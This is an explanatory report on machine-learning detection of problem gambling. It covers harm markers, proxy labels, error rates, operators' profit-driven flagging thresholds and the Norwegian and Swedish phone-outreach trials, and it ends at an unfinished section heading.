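# Harm-detection AI run by firms that profit from the harm

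## How gambling firms detect harmful play

Online gambling companies earn what their customers lose. In many countries they must look for customers harmed by gambling, who tend to lose more than the rest. A company that persuades these customers to gamble less gives up part of its income.

The gambling industry calls a firm licensed to offer betting, casino games, lotteries or bingo an operator. Problem gambling is gambling that damages the gambler's life or escapes their control. It affects about 1.4% of adults worldwide and about 16% of people who play online casino or slot games, according to estimates cited in *The Need for Benchmarks to Advance AI-Enabled Player Risk Detection in Gambling* (Ghaharian, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2025). Regulators in Britain, Germany, Spain, Sweden, Denmark and Ontario, among others, require online operators to assess their customers' risk of problem gambling,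 and operators often use statistical models to do so. Marionneau, Ristolainen and Roukka (2025), in *Duty of care, data science, and gambling harm*, found 11 such commercial systems, six built in-house by operators and five sold by outside vendors. But gambling companies mostly use machine learning and related methods to raise revenue, tune their products and keep players engaged, according to *Deep technologies and safer gambling* (Cardoso, Barroso and colleagues, 2026).

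### From account data to intervention

An online casino records every deposit, bet, win and withdrawal on a customer's account, with the time of each. A physical casino gets such a record only when the visitor puts a loyalty card into the machine. Suppose a man has had an online account for some months and starts depositing more often. He makes 22 deposits in 28 days, some late at night, and his bank refuses a few.

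Software turns this record into markers of harm, which are patterns in account data that researchers and operators take as signs of problem gambling. Five large operators in Britain, including William Hill and Sky Betting & Gaming, agreed on nine markers through the Senet Group, a body that high-street bookmakers had set up in 2014. *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) describes the scheme. Warning signs include making 20 or more deposits in 28 days and making a deposit 2.5 times the customer's average over the past six months. A customer gets 0 to 3 points for each marker, and the total, from 0 to 27, is their risk score.

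Suppose the man's deposits, failed payments and late nights add up to 11 points. The operator treats a score of 7 or less as no risk and flags customers at a threshold of 8. Higher levels start at 10 and 15, so he is on the second of three levels. Each level has its own kind of intervention. Interventions range from an automatic e-mail to closing the account, and in many jurisdictions the operator must stop offering bonuses or certain games to a customer rated high-risk. Finally, the operator monitors whether he deposits less, sets himself a limit, stops or carries on as before.

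McAuliffe and colleagues, whose work Auer and Griffiths summarise, applied the nine markers to records from the bookmaker bwin and found that on an average day fewer than 1% of players scored high enough to trigger an intervention. The highest-scoring players were largely those in the top 1% or 6% by number of bets or money staked. The people this scheme singles out are therefore largely the operator's biggest customers, which gives the operator a reason to set the threshold high.

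The simple way to produce a score is to use a fixed table of points. The French gambling regulator has its own formula, and many operators use machine learning, in which an algorithm learns from past data how much weight to give each marker.

### What the models learn from

To find those weights, developers sort past customers into problem gamblers and others, then fit a model that distinguishes the two groups by their markers. They test the model on customers they held back from the fitting. Sorting the customers is the hard part because account data do not record harm. Developers therefore need a proxy label, an observable event or answer that stands in for harm.

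Many studies have used self-exclusion, a customer's request to be barred from gambling for a set time, as a sign of harmful play. Operators record these requests automatically, and a customer who makes one seems to be admitting that something is wrong. One Canadian study trained models on 2,157 self-excluders and 17,526 other players, and the best single predictor of self-exclusion was how much a player's stakes varied from session to session.

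In her doctoral thesis, *An Empirical Investigation of Responsible Gambling Tool Use*, Catania (2022) examined whether self-exclusion is a good proxy for problem gambling. She used the account records of 7,732 people who had excluded themselves and 141 who had closed their accounts citing a gambling addiction. Among those who chose a six-month exclusion, 50.39% had less than a week of prior activity on the account, and 19.15% had less than a day. She concluded that self-excluders are too varied a group to stand for problem gamblers. Some may well have been problem gamblers with a long history at other sites who opened a new account and thought better of it, but a model cannot learn what harmful play looks like from an account with two days of play on it. Auer and Griffiths also point out that many problem gamblers never exclude themselves, and a model that uses self-exclusion as its label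 for harm learns to treat them as healthy.

The alternative is to ask people directly, as the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI) does with nine questions about the past year, such as whether the person has bet more than they could afford to lose, or gone back to try to win back money. Each answer scores from 0 for "never" to 3 for "almost always", and a total of 8 or more out of 27 indicates problem gambling. (The British operators' risk score also runs to 27, by coincidence, but measures something different.) In their 2022 study, Auer and Griffiths matched the PGSI answers of 1,287 customers of a European online casino with each customer's deposits and bets in the preceding 30 days. The problem gamblers lost more per day and per session, deposited more often within a session, and more often played until the account was nearly empty.

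PGSI answers are a better label than self-exclusion because the questions are directly about harm, but they have faults too. Players in the 2022 study had to find the questionnaire unprompted in the casino's "Responsible Gaming" pages, and people who look there are unlikely to be typical customers. People can also understate their problems or click through without reading. When the same two researchers repeated the study with a North American operator, they discarded 519 of 2,130 responses because the player had finished all nine questions in under a minute.

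The PGSI also covers all of a person's gambling, while the account data cover only one operator, and no questionnaire can fix that mismatch. If the man in the example loses £300 a month at each of five casinos, each casino has a record of only modest losses. Ghaharian and colleagues mention two industry schemes that would let operators pool some information, GamProtect in Britain and a clearing house for self-exclusion data announced by the Responsible Online Gaming Association. Even a pooled record would lack the man's income and debts, and a loss that is trivial for one person can ruin another. The UK Gambling Commission has observed that there are high-risk players at every level of stakes.

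### How often a flag is right

Three measures describe how well a detection system sorts people. Sensitivity is the share of harmed customers that the system flags, and specificity is the share of unharmed customers that it doesn't flag. Either one is easy to perfect alone, since an operator that flags everybody has a sensitivity of 100% and one that flags nobody has a specificity of 100%. Lowering the threshold for flagging a customer raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged customers who are harmed, and unlike the other two measures, it depends heavily on how common harm is among the customers.

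In *Online Gamblers' Preferences for Performance and Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Murch, French and Kairouz (2025) asked 107 Canadian online gamblers to judge 36 hypothetical detection tools. Participants saw bar charts of each tool's error rates and rated, on a seven-point scale, whether it was good enough for real-world use. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the ratings, picked out the cases where it predicted clear approval, and averaged the error rates of those tools. This gave a sensitivity of 73.71% and a specificity of 69.39%, which they propose as minimum standards, although an average is not strictly a minimum, since some of the acceptable tools did worse. Most published systems did not meet both standards.

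Now apply a system that just meets the standard to 10,000 customers, of whom 300, or 3%, are harmed.

| | Harmed | Not harmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 221 | 2,969 | 3,190 |
| Not flagged | 79 | 6,731 | 6,810 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The system catches about 221 of the 300 and misses 79. It also flags about 2,970 people who are fine, because 30.61% of a very large group is a lot of people. Only 221 of the 3,190 flags are right, a positive predictive value of about 7%. In general terms:

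positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence here is the share of customers who are harmed. At 16%, the estimate for online casino and slot players, about 31% of the same system's flags would be correct. At a prevalence of 3% and the same sensitivity, the system would need a specificity of nearly 98% for half its flags to be correct.

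Whether 7% is acceptable depends on what the operator does with a flag. A flagged customer in the example is still more than twice as likely to be harmed as a customer picked at random, and an unnecessary e-mail does little damage. But if counsellors have to phone flagged customers, they may run out of time before they reach the people in trouble. Murch and colleagues also expect operators to resist false flags that make them stop advertising to customers who are fine. The Canadian gamblers never saw this calculation. Their charts showed error rates separately for people with and without gambling problems, and the researchers deliberately left out prevalence. It is unclear whether the participants would still have approved of the system had they seen that it produces 13 wrong flags for every right one.

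### What recent models achieve

*Using Machine-Learning Algorithms to Predict Self-Reported Problem Gambling* (Auer and Griffiths, 2026), a North American study, covered 963 players after excluding people who played only the lottery. Of these, 168 (17%) scored as problem gamblers. On average, they bet about five times as much as the other players and made 34 deposits in 30 days, compared with 14 for the others, although both groups gambled on almost the same number of days.

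Logistic regression, the simplest of the five algorithms, scored highest on the usual summary measure, the area under the curve (AUC), at 0.789. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen problem gambler a higher score than a randomly chosen other player, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. At the threshold used, the model caught 52% of the problem gamblers (its sensitivity), and 23% of its flags were right. Those figures imply that it correctly left around 70% of the other players unflagged (its specificity), which would satisfy the Canadian gamblers, but they wanted a far higher sensitivity. The results are also uncertain because the test set held only about 190 players, roughly 30 of them problem gamblers.

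The same study shows why "accuracy", the share of all customers whom a model classifies correctly, is a poor guide. The support vector machine, another of the five algorithms, was 83% accurate but found only 3% of the problem gamblers. Flagging nobody would have been just as accurate. Vendors and operators still advertise figures like this. Ghaharian and colleagues collected claims of over 80% from Sustainable Interaction, 87% from Mindway AI and over 90% from the operator Entain. Nobody can tell which of these systems is best, or whether any is good, without knowing how each company defined risk, how many customers were at risk, and whether the test used data the model was not trained on.

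Academic results are more open but still hard to compare. A model built on 9,145 customers of Loto-Québec's website reached an AUC of 0.84, better than Auer and Griffiths achieved. But that sample included anyone who had placed even one bet in the past year, and Auer and Griffiths suspect that much of the model's advantage came from separating active players from dormant ones, which an operator can do without a model. In a French study of poker players and of people who bet on sports and horses, Perrot and colleagues correctly identified 85% of problem gamblers but only 12% of the moderate-risk group just below them. This is a serious weakness in an early-warning tool, since the moderate-risk group would benefit most from a warning. Models also tend to get worse as customers and games change.

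Ghaharian and colleagues want the field to adopt a benchmark, a shared set of data and tasks on which anyone can test a model, as other branches of machine learning did long ago. The closest thing so far is an old set of accounts from a single operator, bwin, some of which are labelled as closed because of "gambling problems". The researchers propose a collection of datasets that differ in the type of gambling, the length of the record and how heavily the customers play. One task might be to predict from a player's first seven days whether that player will score 5 or more on the PGSI six months later. Vendors could protect their trade secrets by submitting a sealed program for the benchmark's owners to run on hidden data. But operators own the data and have little reason to share it, especially for a test that might embarrass them. For now, a buyer would have to acquire and test every model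 to find out which works best.

### A European standard without thresholds

Agreement has come more easily on what to measure. In October 2025 the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) approved EN 18144, a voluntary standard that the operators' trade body, the European Gaming and Betting Association, had proposed in 2022. Catania, the author of the thesis on self-exclusion, led the project, according to the trade publication SoloAzar. The document, CEN's *Online gambling*, lists nine markers that an operator should analyse at the least:

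- the volume of stakes
- the speed of play
- deposits
- cancelled withdrawals
- contacts that the player starts
- time spent gambling
- the range of products played
- the use of tools such as deposit limits
- losses

Operators should look at both the level of each marker and any change in it, and compare the customer with other customers as well as with the customer's own past.

The list omits loss-chasing, which means continuing to gamble to win back losses. More than half the players in Auer and Griffiths's 2026 sample admitted to doing it at least sometimes. According to CEN's November 2024 draft of *Online Gambling*, the committee considered a separate marker but dropped it because there was no agreed definition and because chasing should show up in combinations of the other nine. Even a gambling session has no agreed definition. The standard ends a session after five minutes without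 a bet, whereas Auer and Griffiths allow 15, so the two measure session length differently.

The standard sets no thresholds and recommends no interventions, which leaves operators to make the two decisions that cost them money. CEN warns that any limit "will inevitably yield false positives". An operator that uses machine learning has to make all nine markers available to its model, but the model may give some of them no weight. CEN also cautions that following the document does not guarantee a good policy. Still, an operator that has signed up to it can't later claim that nobody looked at the data. The trade body's secretary general told SBC News, in *Landmark EGBA player safety initiative comes to fruition* (2026), that wide adoption would lead to earlier identification of risky play and "ultimately, better protection for players".

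When regulators let operators set their own thresholds, they may discover that a threshold was badly chosen only after it has failed. In March 2025 the UK Gambling Commission fined Corbett Bookmakers about £0.7 million, in part because the firm failed to flag a customer who staked £23,674 in 13 days.

### Prediction and harm

Identifying harmed customers earlier protects them only if the intervention that follows works. An operator can calculate a model's sensitivity, specificity and AUC before contacting any customers, so these figures don't measure whether the customers are helped. Even if a perfect model flagged all 300 harmed customers in the example and nobody else, they would be no better off if the operator only sent them an e-mail that they deleted. A crude model could do more good if a strict loss limit followed every flag. Ghaharian and colleagues describe the effectiveness of current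 systems as a largely unanswered question. Answering it requires comparing flagged customers who received an intervention with similar customers who did not, and following both groups for long enough to see whether their losses and other harms decrease. Ideally the comparison would cover several operators, because a customer who stops gambling at one casino may have moved to another.

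## Why a firm's best alarm threshold differs from the public's

Even an effective intervention doesn't help a customer whose risk score stays below the threshold. Regulators mostly let the operator set the threshold. An operator that cares only about profit will generally set it higher than the public would want, even if its model is excellent and nobody in the company misrepresents what the scores mean.

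### The two thresholds

Let p be the probability that a particular customer is harmed. An operator can estimate it from a risk score by checking how many past customers with the same score turned out to be problem gamblers. It then has to decide whether to intervene, for instance by phoning the customer and imposing a loss limit. The decision depends on six amounts, shown here with invented values for illustration:

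| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| k | cost of contacting the customer | £10 |
| m_N | revenue lost by intervening on an unharmed customer | £20 |
| m_H | revenue lost by intervening on a harmed customer | £400 |
| F | penalty the operator expects to avoid by helping a harmed customer | £500 |
| H | harm prevented by helping a harmed customer | £1,000 |
| u | enjoyment an unharmed customer loses | £20 |

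F already accounts for the chance that the regulator never finds out. If neglecting a harmed customer costs the operator £25,000 when the regulator finds out, which happens one time in 50, F is £500.

Contact costs the operator k whoever the customer is. The operator also loses m_H if the customer is harmed, which has probability p, and m_N if not. In return it avoids F, but only if the customer is harmed. Intervening therefore pays when

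pF > k + p·m_H + (1 − p)·m_N

which rearranges to

p > (k + m_N) ÷ (F + m_N − m_H)

With the values in the table this is 30 ÷ 120, or 0.25, so the operator leaves a customer alone until the chance that they are harmed reaches one in four. If F is no more than k + m_H, the operator never intervenes, because even with a customer who is certainly harmed, it would spend £10 and give up £400 to avoid a penalty worth no more than £410.

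For the public, the lost revenue drops out of the sum, because money the operator doesn't win stays with the customer. The remaining costs are the contact itself and the spoiled enjoyment of people who were fine. The public would want an intervention when pH > k + (1 − p)u, or

p > (k + u) ÷ (H + u)

which is 30 ÷ 1,020, or about 0.03.

Suppose a customer has a 10% chance of being harmed. Intervening prevents an average of £100 of harm and costs the public an average of £28. It saves the operator an average of £50 in penalties but costs the operator £68, so the operator does nothing. The same conflict arises for every customer whose chance of harm is between 3% and 25%. In the earlier example of 10,000 customers, about 7% of the system's flags were correct, so on these numbers the operator would rather ignore a typical flag even though the public would want it to act.

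The operator's threshold is also very sensitive to F. If F falls from £500 to £430, perhaps because the regulator has become a little less attentive, the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.6. At £405 the operator never acts. To bring the operator's threshold down to the public's, F would have to be £1,400, the harm plus the revenue the operator gives up. H should also include harm to people other than the gambler, which never appears in the operator's accounts. *Gambling Harm* (2020), a House of Lords committee report, estimates that each problem gambler adversely affects six other people.

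### How much revenue comes from harmed customers

The gap between the thresholds depends heavily on m_H. If harmed customers were worth no more to the operator than anyone else, so that m_H was also £20, the operator's threshold would be 0.06. Evidence on how much more they are worth comes from account records, which measure spending accurately but don't show who is harmed, and from surveys, which can ask about harm but rely on people's poor memory of what they spent.

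The best account data come from *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* (Forrest and McHale, 2024), which covers 139,152 accounts at seven British operators in the year to June 2019, weighted to represent about 10 million. The 1% of customers who staked the most supplied 37.4% of revenue, the top 5% supplied 66.9%, and the bottom half supplied 0.51%. Forrest and McHale ranked customers by stakes because ranking by losses gives the biggest losers a share above 100%, since their losses also pay for other customers' winnings. Everyone in the top 1% staked more than £70,000 in the year. A typical loss at that level was a few thousand pounds, when the median British household had £29,400 of disposable income.

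Newer American figures show a similar pattern. *Damning Analysis Finds That Sports Betting Platforms Are Making Almost All Their Revenue...* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a November 2026 Bloomberg analysis, which found that the least active two-thirds of sportsbook customers supply just 2.7% of estimated revenue. Without the people who deposit hundreds of times a year, sportsbooks could lose around 60% of their revenue. The top 1% of depositors lost about 78 cents of each dollar they put in, compared with 39 cents for the vast majority. The full headline attributes that revenue to problem gamblers, which is too strong, because Bloomberg measured how active people were, not whether they had a gambling problem. At one sportsbook, PointsBet, VIP customers were 0.5% of sports bettors and supplied more than 70% of revenue in 2019 and 2020, according to internal documents cited in The Wall Street Journal's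 *A Psychiatrist Tried to Quit Gambling. Betting Apps Kept Her Hooked* (2025).

A study of Connecticut reported by CT Mirror (2024) found that the 1.8% of residents with gambling problems supply 21.5% of revenue from legal gambling. Their share ranges from 12.4% for lotteries to 51.0% for sports betting. Adding the 4.9% of residents at risk brings the total to nearly 71%. In Massachusetts, the same two groups supplied 74% of casino revenue in 2013–14 and 90% in 2021–22, according to UMass Amherst. An estimate for France, discussed later with the regulator's algorithm, is about 60%.

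The best-known British figures come from a 2020 House of Lords report, which said that problem gamblers, then estimated at under 1% of adults, supplied 25% of the gambling industry's profits, and that another 4% at lower risk supplied 35%. The Gambling Commission now finds that 2.4% of adults score 8 or more on the Problem Gambling Severity Index, the threshold for problem gambling, so the 2020 profit shares may no longer hold.

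All the survey-based shares are rough. Forrest and McHale cite an Australian test in which 514 customers of a betting site reported how much they had won or lost there in the past 30 days, and only 4.1% came within 10% of the true figure.

Heavy spending and harm overlap much less than these numbers might suggest. In a Finnish survey summarised in *Gambling consumption and harm*, a systematic review, problem gamblers made up 2.8% of gamblers but 18.8% of spending, so on average they spent about eight times as much as other gamblers. Yet only 29% of the heaviest spenders were problem gamblers. If m_H were eight times m_N, or £160, the operator's threshold would be 0.08, much closer to the public's but still nearly three times as high.

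Kenneth Wilbur, who co-wrote a University of California study of legalised online gambling, suggests in remarks carried by the campaign group Stop Predatory Gambling that much of the revenue comes from wealthy "whales", while most of the problems are probably among lower-income "minnows". A minnow's m_H is small, so helping one costs the operator little. But F is probably small too, because British penalties have typically been for failing to check on customers who were losing large amounts. If m_H is £30 and F is £40, the operator still never acts.

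### Other places where revenue can enter

An operator could adopt the public's threshold and still protect its revenue elsewhere in the system:

- The label. The operator can train its model on self-exclusion, which misses many problem gamblers.
- The time window. A model that looks back seven days has forgotten a disastrous weekend a fortnight ago, and one that compares customers only with their own past will see nothing odd in someone who always loses heavily.
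- The number of risk tiers. If the rules stop bonuses for "high-risk" customers, an extra tier just below that one lets the bonuses continue.
- The strength of the intervention. An e-mail costs almost nothing and loses almost no revenue, while a loss limit on a heavy loser is expensive.
- Staffing. If the team can phone 50 people a day, the real threshold is the score of the fiftieth person on the list, whatever the policy document says.
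- Exemptions for VIP customers. The operator may leave their flags to a VIP host, whose job is to keep them betting.
- The measure of success. An operator that counts messages sent has no reason to find out whether anyone lost less.

This can happen if a team simply checks how each proposed change would affect revenue and drops the ones that look expensive, without anyone proposing to exploit addicts. Meta went further and set an explicit limit on the revenue it would give up by acting against scam advertisers (discussed later).

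Two investigations of DraftKings, one of the largest American sportsbooks, show that it combined weak interventions with VIP treatment. Joe Early, a restaurant manager, wagered more than a million dollars over two years and lost more than $100,000. *He Lost Everything Betting on Sports — Except for VIP Perks at DraftKings* (Pearson, Simani and Park, 2026) reports that he crossed thresholds the company says it uses to spot potential problem gamblers. DraftKings sent him nearly 300 responsible-gaming messages, but it also promoted him to its second-highest VIP tier, with perks that included an event on the Boston Celtics' home court. Early doesn't remember the messages ever interrupting his betting.

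The other investigation was an experiment. In *I Deliberately Bet Like a Problem Gambler. DraftKings Made Me a VIP* (Pearson and Alcantara, 2026), Pearson chased losses on purpose, lost $1,800 on basketball in one night, and the next day received an invitation to the company's "VIP Showcase". The first responsible-gaming prompt Pearson saw was required by law and had not been triggered by his betting. These are two accounts, one of them picked because it ended badly, so they don't show how DraftKings treats a typical flagged customer. They do fit the formula's prediction that, when a regulator gives credit for contact alone, a company will send plenty of messages, because they are cheap, and take few steps that would lose it a good customer.

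### The case that preventing harm pays

Operators can reasonably reply that the example sets m_H too high and F too low. A bankrupt customer stops betting, so if the losses were about to end anyway, an intervention gives up less revenue than it seems to. A customer who gambles moderately for ten years may also be worth more than one who goes broke in six months. Halving m_H to £200 lowers the operator's threshold to 0.09. The House of Lords committee accepted part of this argument, writing that companies have no incentive to ruin their customers but "every incentive to keep them gambling, even when problems are looming". The strength of the argument depends on how soon the customer would be ruined, how easily the operator can replace them, and whether its managers answer for this quarter's revenue or the next decade's.

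Fines, reputation and staff can all raise F. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy, reviewed these pressures in *Using behavioural market design to align gambling operator incentives with consumer interests* (2023) and judged them too weak to make operators prevent harm except at the extreme end. Kindred's share price fell by just over 2% after a £7.1 million fine, but shares move that much for many reasons. Norwich City dropped the betting company BK8 as a sponsor in 2021 over its provocative adverts, but Aston Villa later signed a deal with it. Industries that people see as immoral seem to have to pay higher wages, which would give operators some reason to behave well, though the consultancy calls for more research on whether this works in gambling.

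The best evidence for the defence comes from Britain after 2017, when the Gambling Commission began to fine operators more often and more heavily. Forrest and McHale report that the number of customers losing more than £500 a month later fell by 8%. One large operator reportedly cut the share of its income that came from "high spending customers" from 19% to 5%, but it did not say how it defined them. Gross gambling yield, the British term for gross gaming revenue, fell by about 16% at the largest online operators, which the Commission attributed to a policy of withdrawing from riskier customers. Operators can evidently give up a lot of revenue, but they did so under the threat of fines and while the government was reviewing gambling law, so the episode is stronger evidence that F matters than that prevention pays by itself. The fines totalled £188 million between 2017 and March 2023, less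 than 3% of what British online gamblers lose in a single year.

A government can also take part of the decision away from operators. In its 2023 white paper *High Stakes*, the Department for Culture, Media and Sport complained of interventions "coming too late, or in some cases not at all". It proposed detailed financial checks on anyone who loses £1,000 in 24 hours or £2,000 in 90 days, with half those limits for people under 25, and expected them to affect about 3% of accounts.

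### Honest caution or protected revenue

A high threshold may also reflect a sincere worry about false alarms. Forrest and McHale cite Australian research in which only 7–12% of people who gambled above the proposed safe limits were experiencing harm. Some big spenders are rich and may resent being asked for their bank statements. If an intrusive intervention deprives an unharmed customer of £200 of enjoyment instead of £20, the public's threshold rises from 0.03 to 0.175. Customers may also move to unlicensed sites, in which case the intervention prevents less harm than it appears to. An operator with no interest in revenue would choose a threshold of 0.25, the same as the profit-seeking operator in the example, if it believed each phone call prevented only £100 of harm.

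The threshold alone therefore can't reveal the operator's motive, but other evidence could. One test is to compare how the operator treats customers who have the same probability of harm but bring in different amounts of revenue. Concern about false alarms doesn't justify treating the more lucrative customers more gently, and their larger losses are, if anything, a reason to act sooner. Another test is to look at steps that barely affect an unharmed customer, such as withdrawing VIP offers like free dinners. If an operator warns a flagged customer but keeps sending the offers, it can't easily explain this as fear of bothering people who are fine.

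Internal records would help too, especially if they show whether firms changed thresholds after new evidence about accuracy or after poor quarterly results. To test the claim that prevention pays, an operator could lower the threshold for a random half of its customers and compare the two halves' revenue and harm over several years. If the claim is right, the half with the lower threshold should bring in at least as much money, and the operator would have a strong reason to publish the result.

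Outsiders have come close to having the data for the first of these tests. The records Forrest and McHale used included each operator's safer-gambling contacts with each customer. But they got access on the condition that nobody analyse any operator separately, and the operators barred them from sharing the data with anyone else.

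## Phone calls to the heaviest losers in Norway and Sweden

The best evidence that an operator can get its heaviest losers to gamble less comes from Norsk Tipping, a gambling company owned by the Norwegian state. In 2017 it randomly chose which of these customers to phone, which to write to and which to leave alone. The customers it reached by phone cut their gambling by 30% over the following year, compared with 7% for those it left alone.

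### The Norsk Tipping trial

Norsk Tipping first tried the idea on about 80 customers and then on almost 400, according to Jakob Jonsson, a psychologist at Stockholm University, in *New research*, an article for the company's website. Jonsson then led the full trial. His team drew 3,009 people from the 10,000 customers (0.5% of the total) who had lost the most in the previous 12 months, and formed 1,003 groups of three, matched by sex, age and net losses. In each group they randomly assigned one person to a phone call, one to a letter and one to no contact. The average participant was 53 years old and had lost 88,197 kroner (about €9,300) in 2016.

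*Reaching Out to Big Losers* (Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues, 2020) describes calls made by Norsk Tipping employees trained in motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for changing. The caller explained that the company was contacting the customers who had lost the most, asked the customer to guess their loss for the past year, and offered to tell them the true amount. Jonsson writes that customers typically guessed between 20% and 60% of the true amount. The caller then encouraged any sign that the customer wanted to cut down and offered to help, for instance by lowering the monthly loss limit that every Norsk Tipping player must set. Calls lasted six minutes on average. The letter covered the same points as far as the format allowed.

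The researchers measured theoretical loss, the amount staked times the house's average margin. If a game pays back 96% of stakes on average, 1,000 kroner of bets count as a loss of 40 kroner, whether the player won or lost. This removes luck from the comparison. The 12-week results come from Jonsson's doctoral thesis, *Preventing problem gambling* (2019), and the 12-month results from *Reaching out to big losers leads to sustained reductions in gambling* (Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues, 2020).

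| | Fall in theoretical loss over 12 weeks | Fall over 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Phone call | 29% | 30% |
| Letter | 15% | 13% |
| No contact | 3% | 7% |

The group that was not contacted probably lost less because people chosen for unusually heavy losses tend to lose less afterwards anyway. The effect of the call is therefore closer to 23 percentage points than to 30. Participants' theoretical loss had averaged about 5,500 kroner every four weeks, so a 23-point reduction comes to about 16,000 kroner (€1,700) a year per customer. Norsk Tipping gave up that revenue for a six-minute conversation, far more than it paid the caller in wages. However, more than 93% of the customers were still with the company a year later.

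The 12-month percentages come from only 596 of the 1,003 groups, those in which both the call and the letter reached the right person. This overstates the call's effect if people who answer and agree to talk are also readier to change. An intention-to-treat analysis guards against this by counting everyone under the condition they were assigned to, including those who never answered. In this analysis the call still beat no contact (p < 0.001), and so did the letter, whose advantage was statistically clear only in this larger sample. The effect must be smaller, though, because callers reached only 633 of the 1,003 people on their list. If the other 370 cut back no more than the people who weren't contacted, the average reduction for everyone assigned to a call would be roughly 22%.

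Norsk Tipping had no say in the trial's design or in what the researchers published. Jonsson isn't entirely disinterested, since Stockholm University's page *Jakob Jonsson* lists his usual workplace as Sustainable Interaction, which sells detection systems.

### Who responded, and whether they were harmed

The researchers also sorted participants into six types by what they played. Among people who took a call, the differences between types were mostly too small to be sure of, although casino players seemed to cut back more than lottery players (p = 0.064). The advantage of a call over a letter varied more by game. Calls clearly worked better than letters for casino players and for people who mixed lotteries with other games, while heavy lottery players did about as well with a letter. Sports bettors and people who played gambling machines fell in between. By the end of the call, staff judged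 58% of the casino players motivated to change, compared with 38% of the sports bettors and 26% of the lottery players.

*Reaching out to big losers*, a later analysis by Jonsson, Munck and colleagues (2023), compared the 596 people who took a call with matched customers who were not contacted. The call worked best on the customers with the highest theoretical losses, and on men, casino and sports gamblers, and the young and middle-aged. If that is right, the calls that do the most good also cost the operator the most revenue. But the researchers looked for these subgroup differences after the trial ended, and some will appear by chance if enough subgroups are compared.

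Norsk Tipping found these customers by ranking accounts by losses and taking the top of the list, which required no AI. The trial therefore supports using phone calls but provides almost no evidence about detection models. The researchers also did not measure how many participants were problem gamblers. If participants resembled the heaviest spenders in the Finnish survey cited earlier, most were not problem gamblers, and many of that majority may have cut down because they hadn't known how much they were spending. The average effect could then hide a weak effect on the people who most needed help.

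Lower spending is also an imperfect measure of reduced harm. Someone who had been losing 88,000 kroner a year and cut that by 30% would still lose about 62,000. Commenting on the trial in Science Norway's *Gamblers played and lost less after gaming company contacted them*, social work professor Hans Jørgen Weihe pointed out that gambling problems often last a lifetime and that people relapse after long gaps. A year of account data would miss those later relapses.

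### Losses that move to another operator

Weihe also warned that people may hide their gambling by playing elsewhere. Norsk Tipping could see only its own accounts. It had almost 80% of Norway's regulated market, but foreign sites also compete for Norwegian players, especially in online casino games. *How Norsk Tipping prevents problem gambling among online casino players* (2023) puts the company's share of that category at only about 60%. Casino players, who seemed to respond best to the calls, therefore also had the most alternatives to Norsk Tipping.

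To cancel the whole effect, the average customer who took a call would have had to lose an extra 1,300 kroner or so with other operators every four weeks. That seems a lot for a group in which many people had just learned how much they were losing, but the trial can't rule it out, and even half that amount would halve the benefit. National statistics are little help. Focus Gaming News' *Norway takes feedback on national problem gambling strategy* mentions an apparent decline in unlicensed play, but it was published years after the trial. The figures are also uncertain. In January, Karolinska Institutet (2026) announced a review of the uncertainties in how Nordic countries measure offshore gambling.

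The only direct evidence on displacement after such calls comes from Sweden, whose state-owned operator, Svenska Spel, also phones customers. Håkansson, Franklin and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible gambling through a motivational telephone intervention to high-risk gamblers*, surveyed customers about ten days after a call. Of the 197 who responded, 40% had since gambled with another operator, but only 7% had tried one they had never used before. So the calls don't seem to have led many people to try new operators. But most of these customers already gambled with other operators. In the year before the call, 52% had bet on sports and 41% had played online casino games with them. The survey recorded where people had gambled but not how much they had lost there, so it can't show whether they moved their losses to accounts they already had.

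In the same survey, four in five respondents described the call as mainly a good experience, and 13% said it annoyed or angered them. These figures may understate resentment, however, because the researchers had invited 900 people, and someone angry with the company is probably less likely to fill in its questionnaire, even for a gift card worth about €9.

### Svenska Spel's comparison with people who didn't answer

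Svenska Spel lost its monopoly on online betting in 2019 and now competes with private companies for sports and casino customers. It phones people who have lost more than about €9,000 in a year, or €900 in a month if they are under 25, and people whose answers to a self-test suggest a gambling problem. The loss threshold has changed over time, according to *Responsible Gambling Telephone Intervention to High-Risk Gamblers by a State-Owned Gambling Operator* (Håkansson, Franklin and colleagues, 2020). It depended partly on staffing, because the company had two or three full-time callers, who aimed to reach everyone with a worrying self-test result and "as many high-loss gamblers as possible".

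*Motivational telephone intervention to risk gamblers by a state-owned gambling operator* (Håkansson, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) compares 1,420 Svenska Spel customers who completed a call between September 2019 and April 2020 with 1,504 who didn't answer after three attempts. In the next four weeks, 10% of the first group and 5% of the second set a new or lower limit, while 11% of the first and 8% of the second excluded themselves. Average theoretical loss fell by about 25% in the first group and 19% in the second. In the first group, 18% stopped gambling with Svenska Spel, compared with 15% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance.

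These results are much weaker evidence than the Norwegian trial, because the people who answered the phone differed from those who didn't. They were older, more often male and had recently lost more. The researchers adjusted for such differences in their analyses of limits, self-exclusion and stopping, but couldn't adjust for what they hadn't recorded, such as whether someone was avoiding unknown numbers because of debts. They also left out 241 customers who answered but refused to talk. The comparison group, which nobody reached, still includes people who would have refused, and this tilts the result in favour of the calls. Three of the four authors worked for Svenska Spel.

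The team had ethical reasons for not randomising. They would have had to deliberately not call some people who seemed to be in trouble, and asking for their consent first might itself have prompted them to change. Norsk Tipping accepted the first drawback when it left 1,003 of its heaviest losers alone. Without randomising, Svenska Spel has called thousands of people but has not reliably found out how much the calls help them.

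The phone calls may work because of the conversation. *Inviting online gamblers to do a self-test* (Jonsson, Lakew and Linder, 2025) found that invitations alone had no detectable effect on gambling or on the use of protective tools.

### Calls to customers flagged by an algorithm

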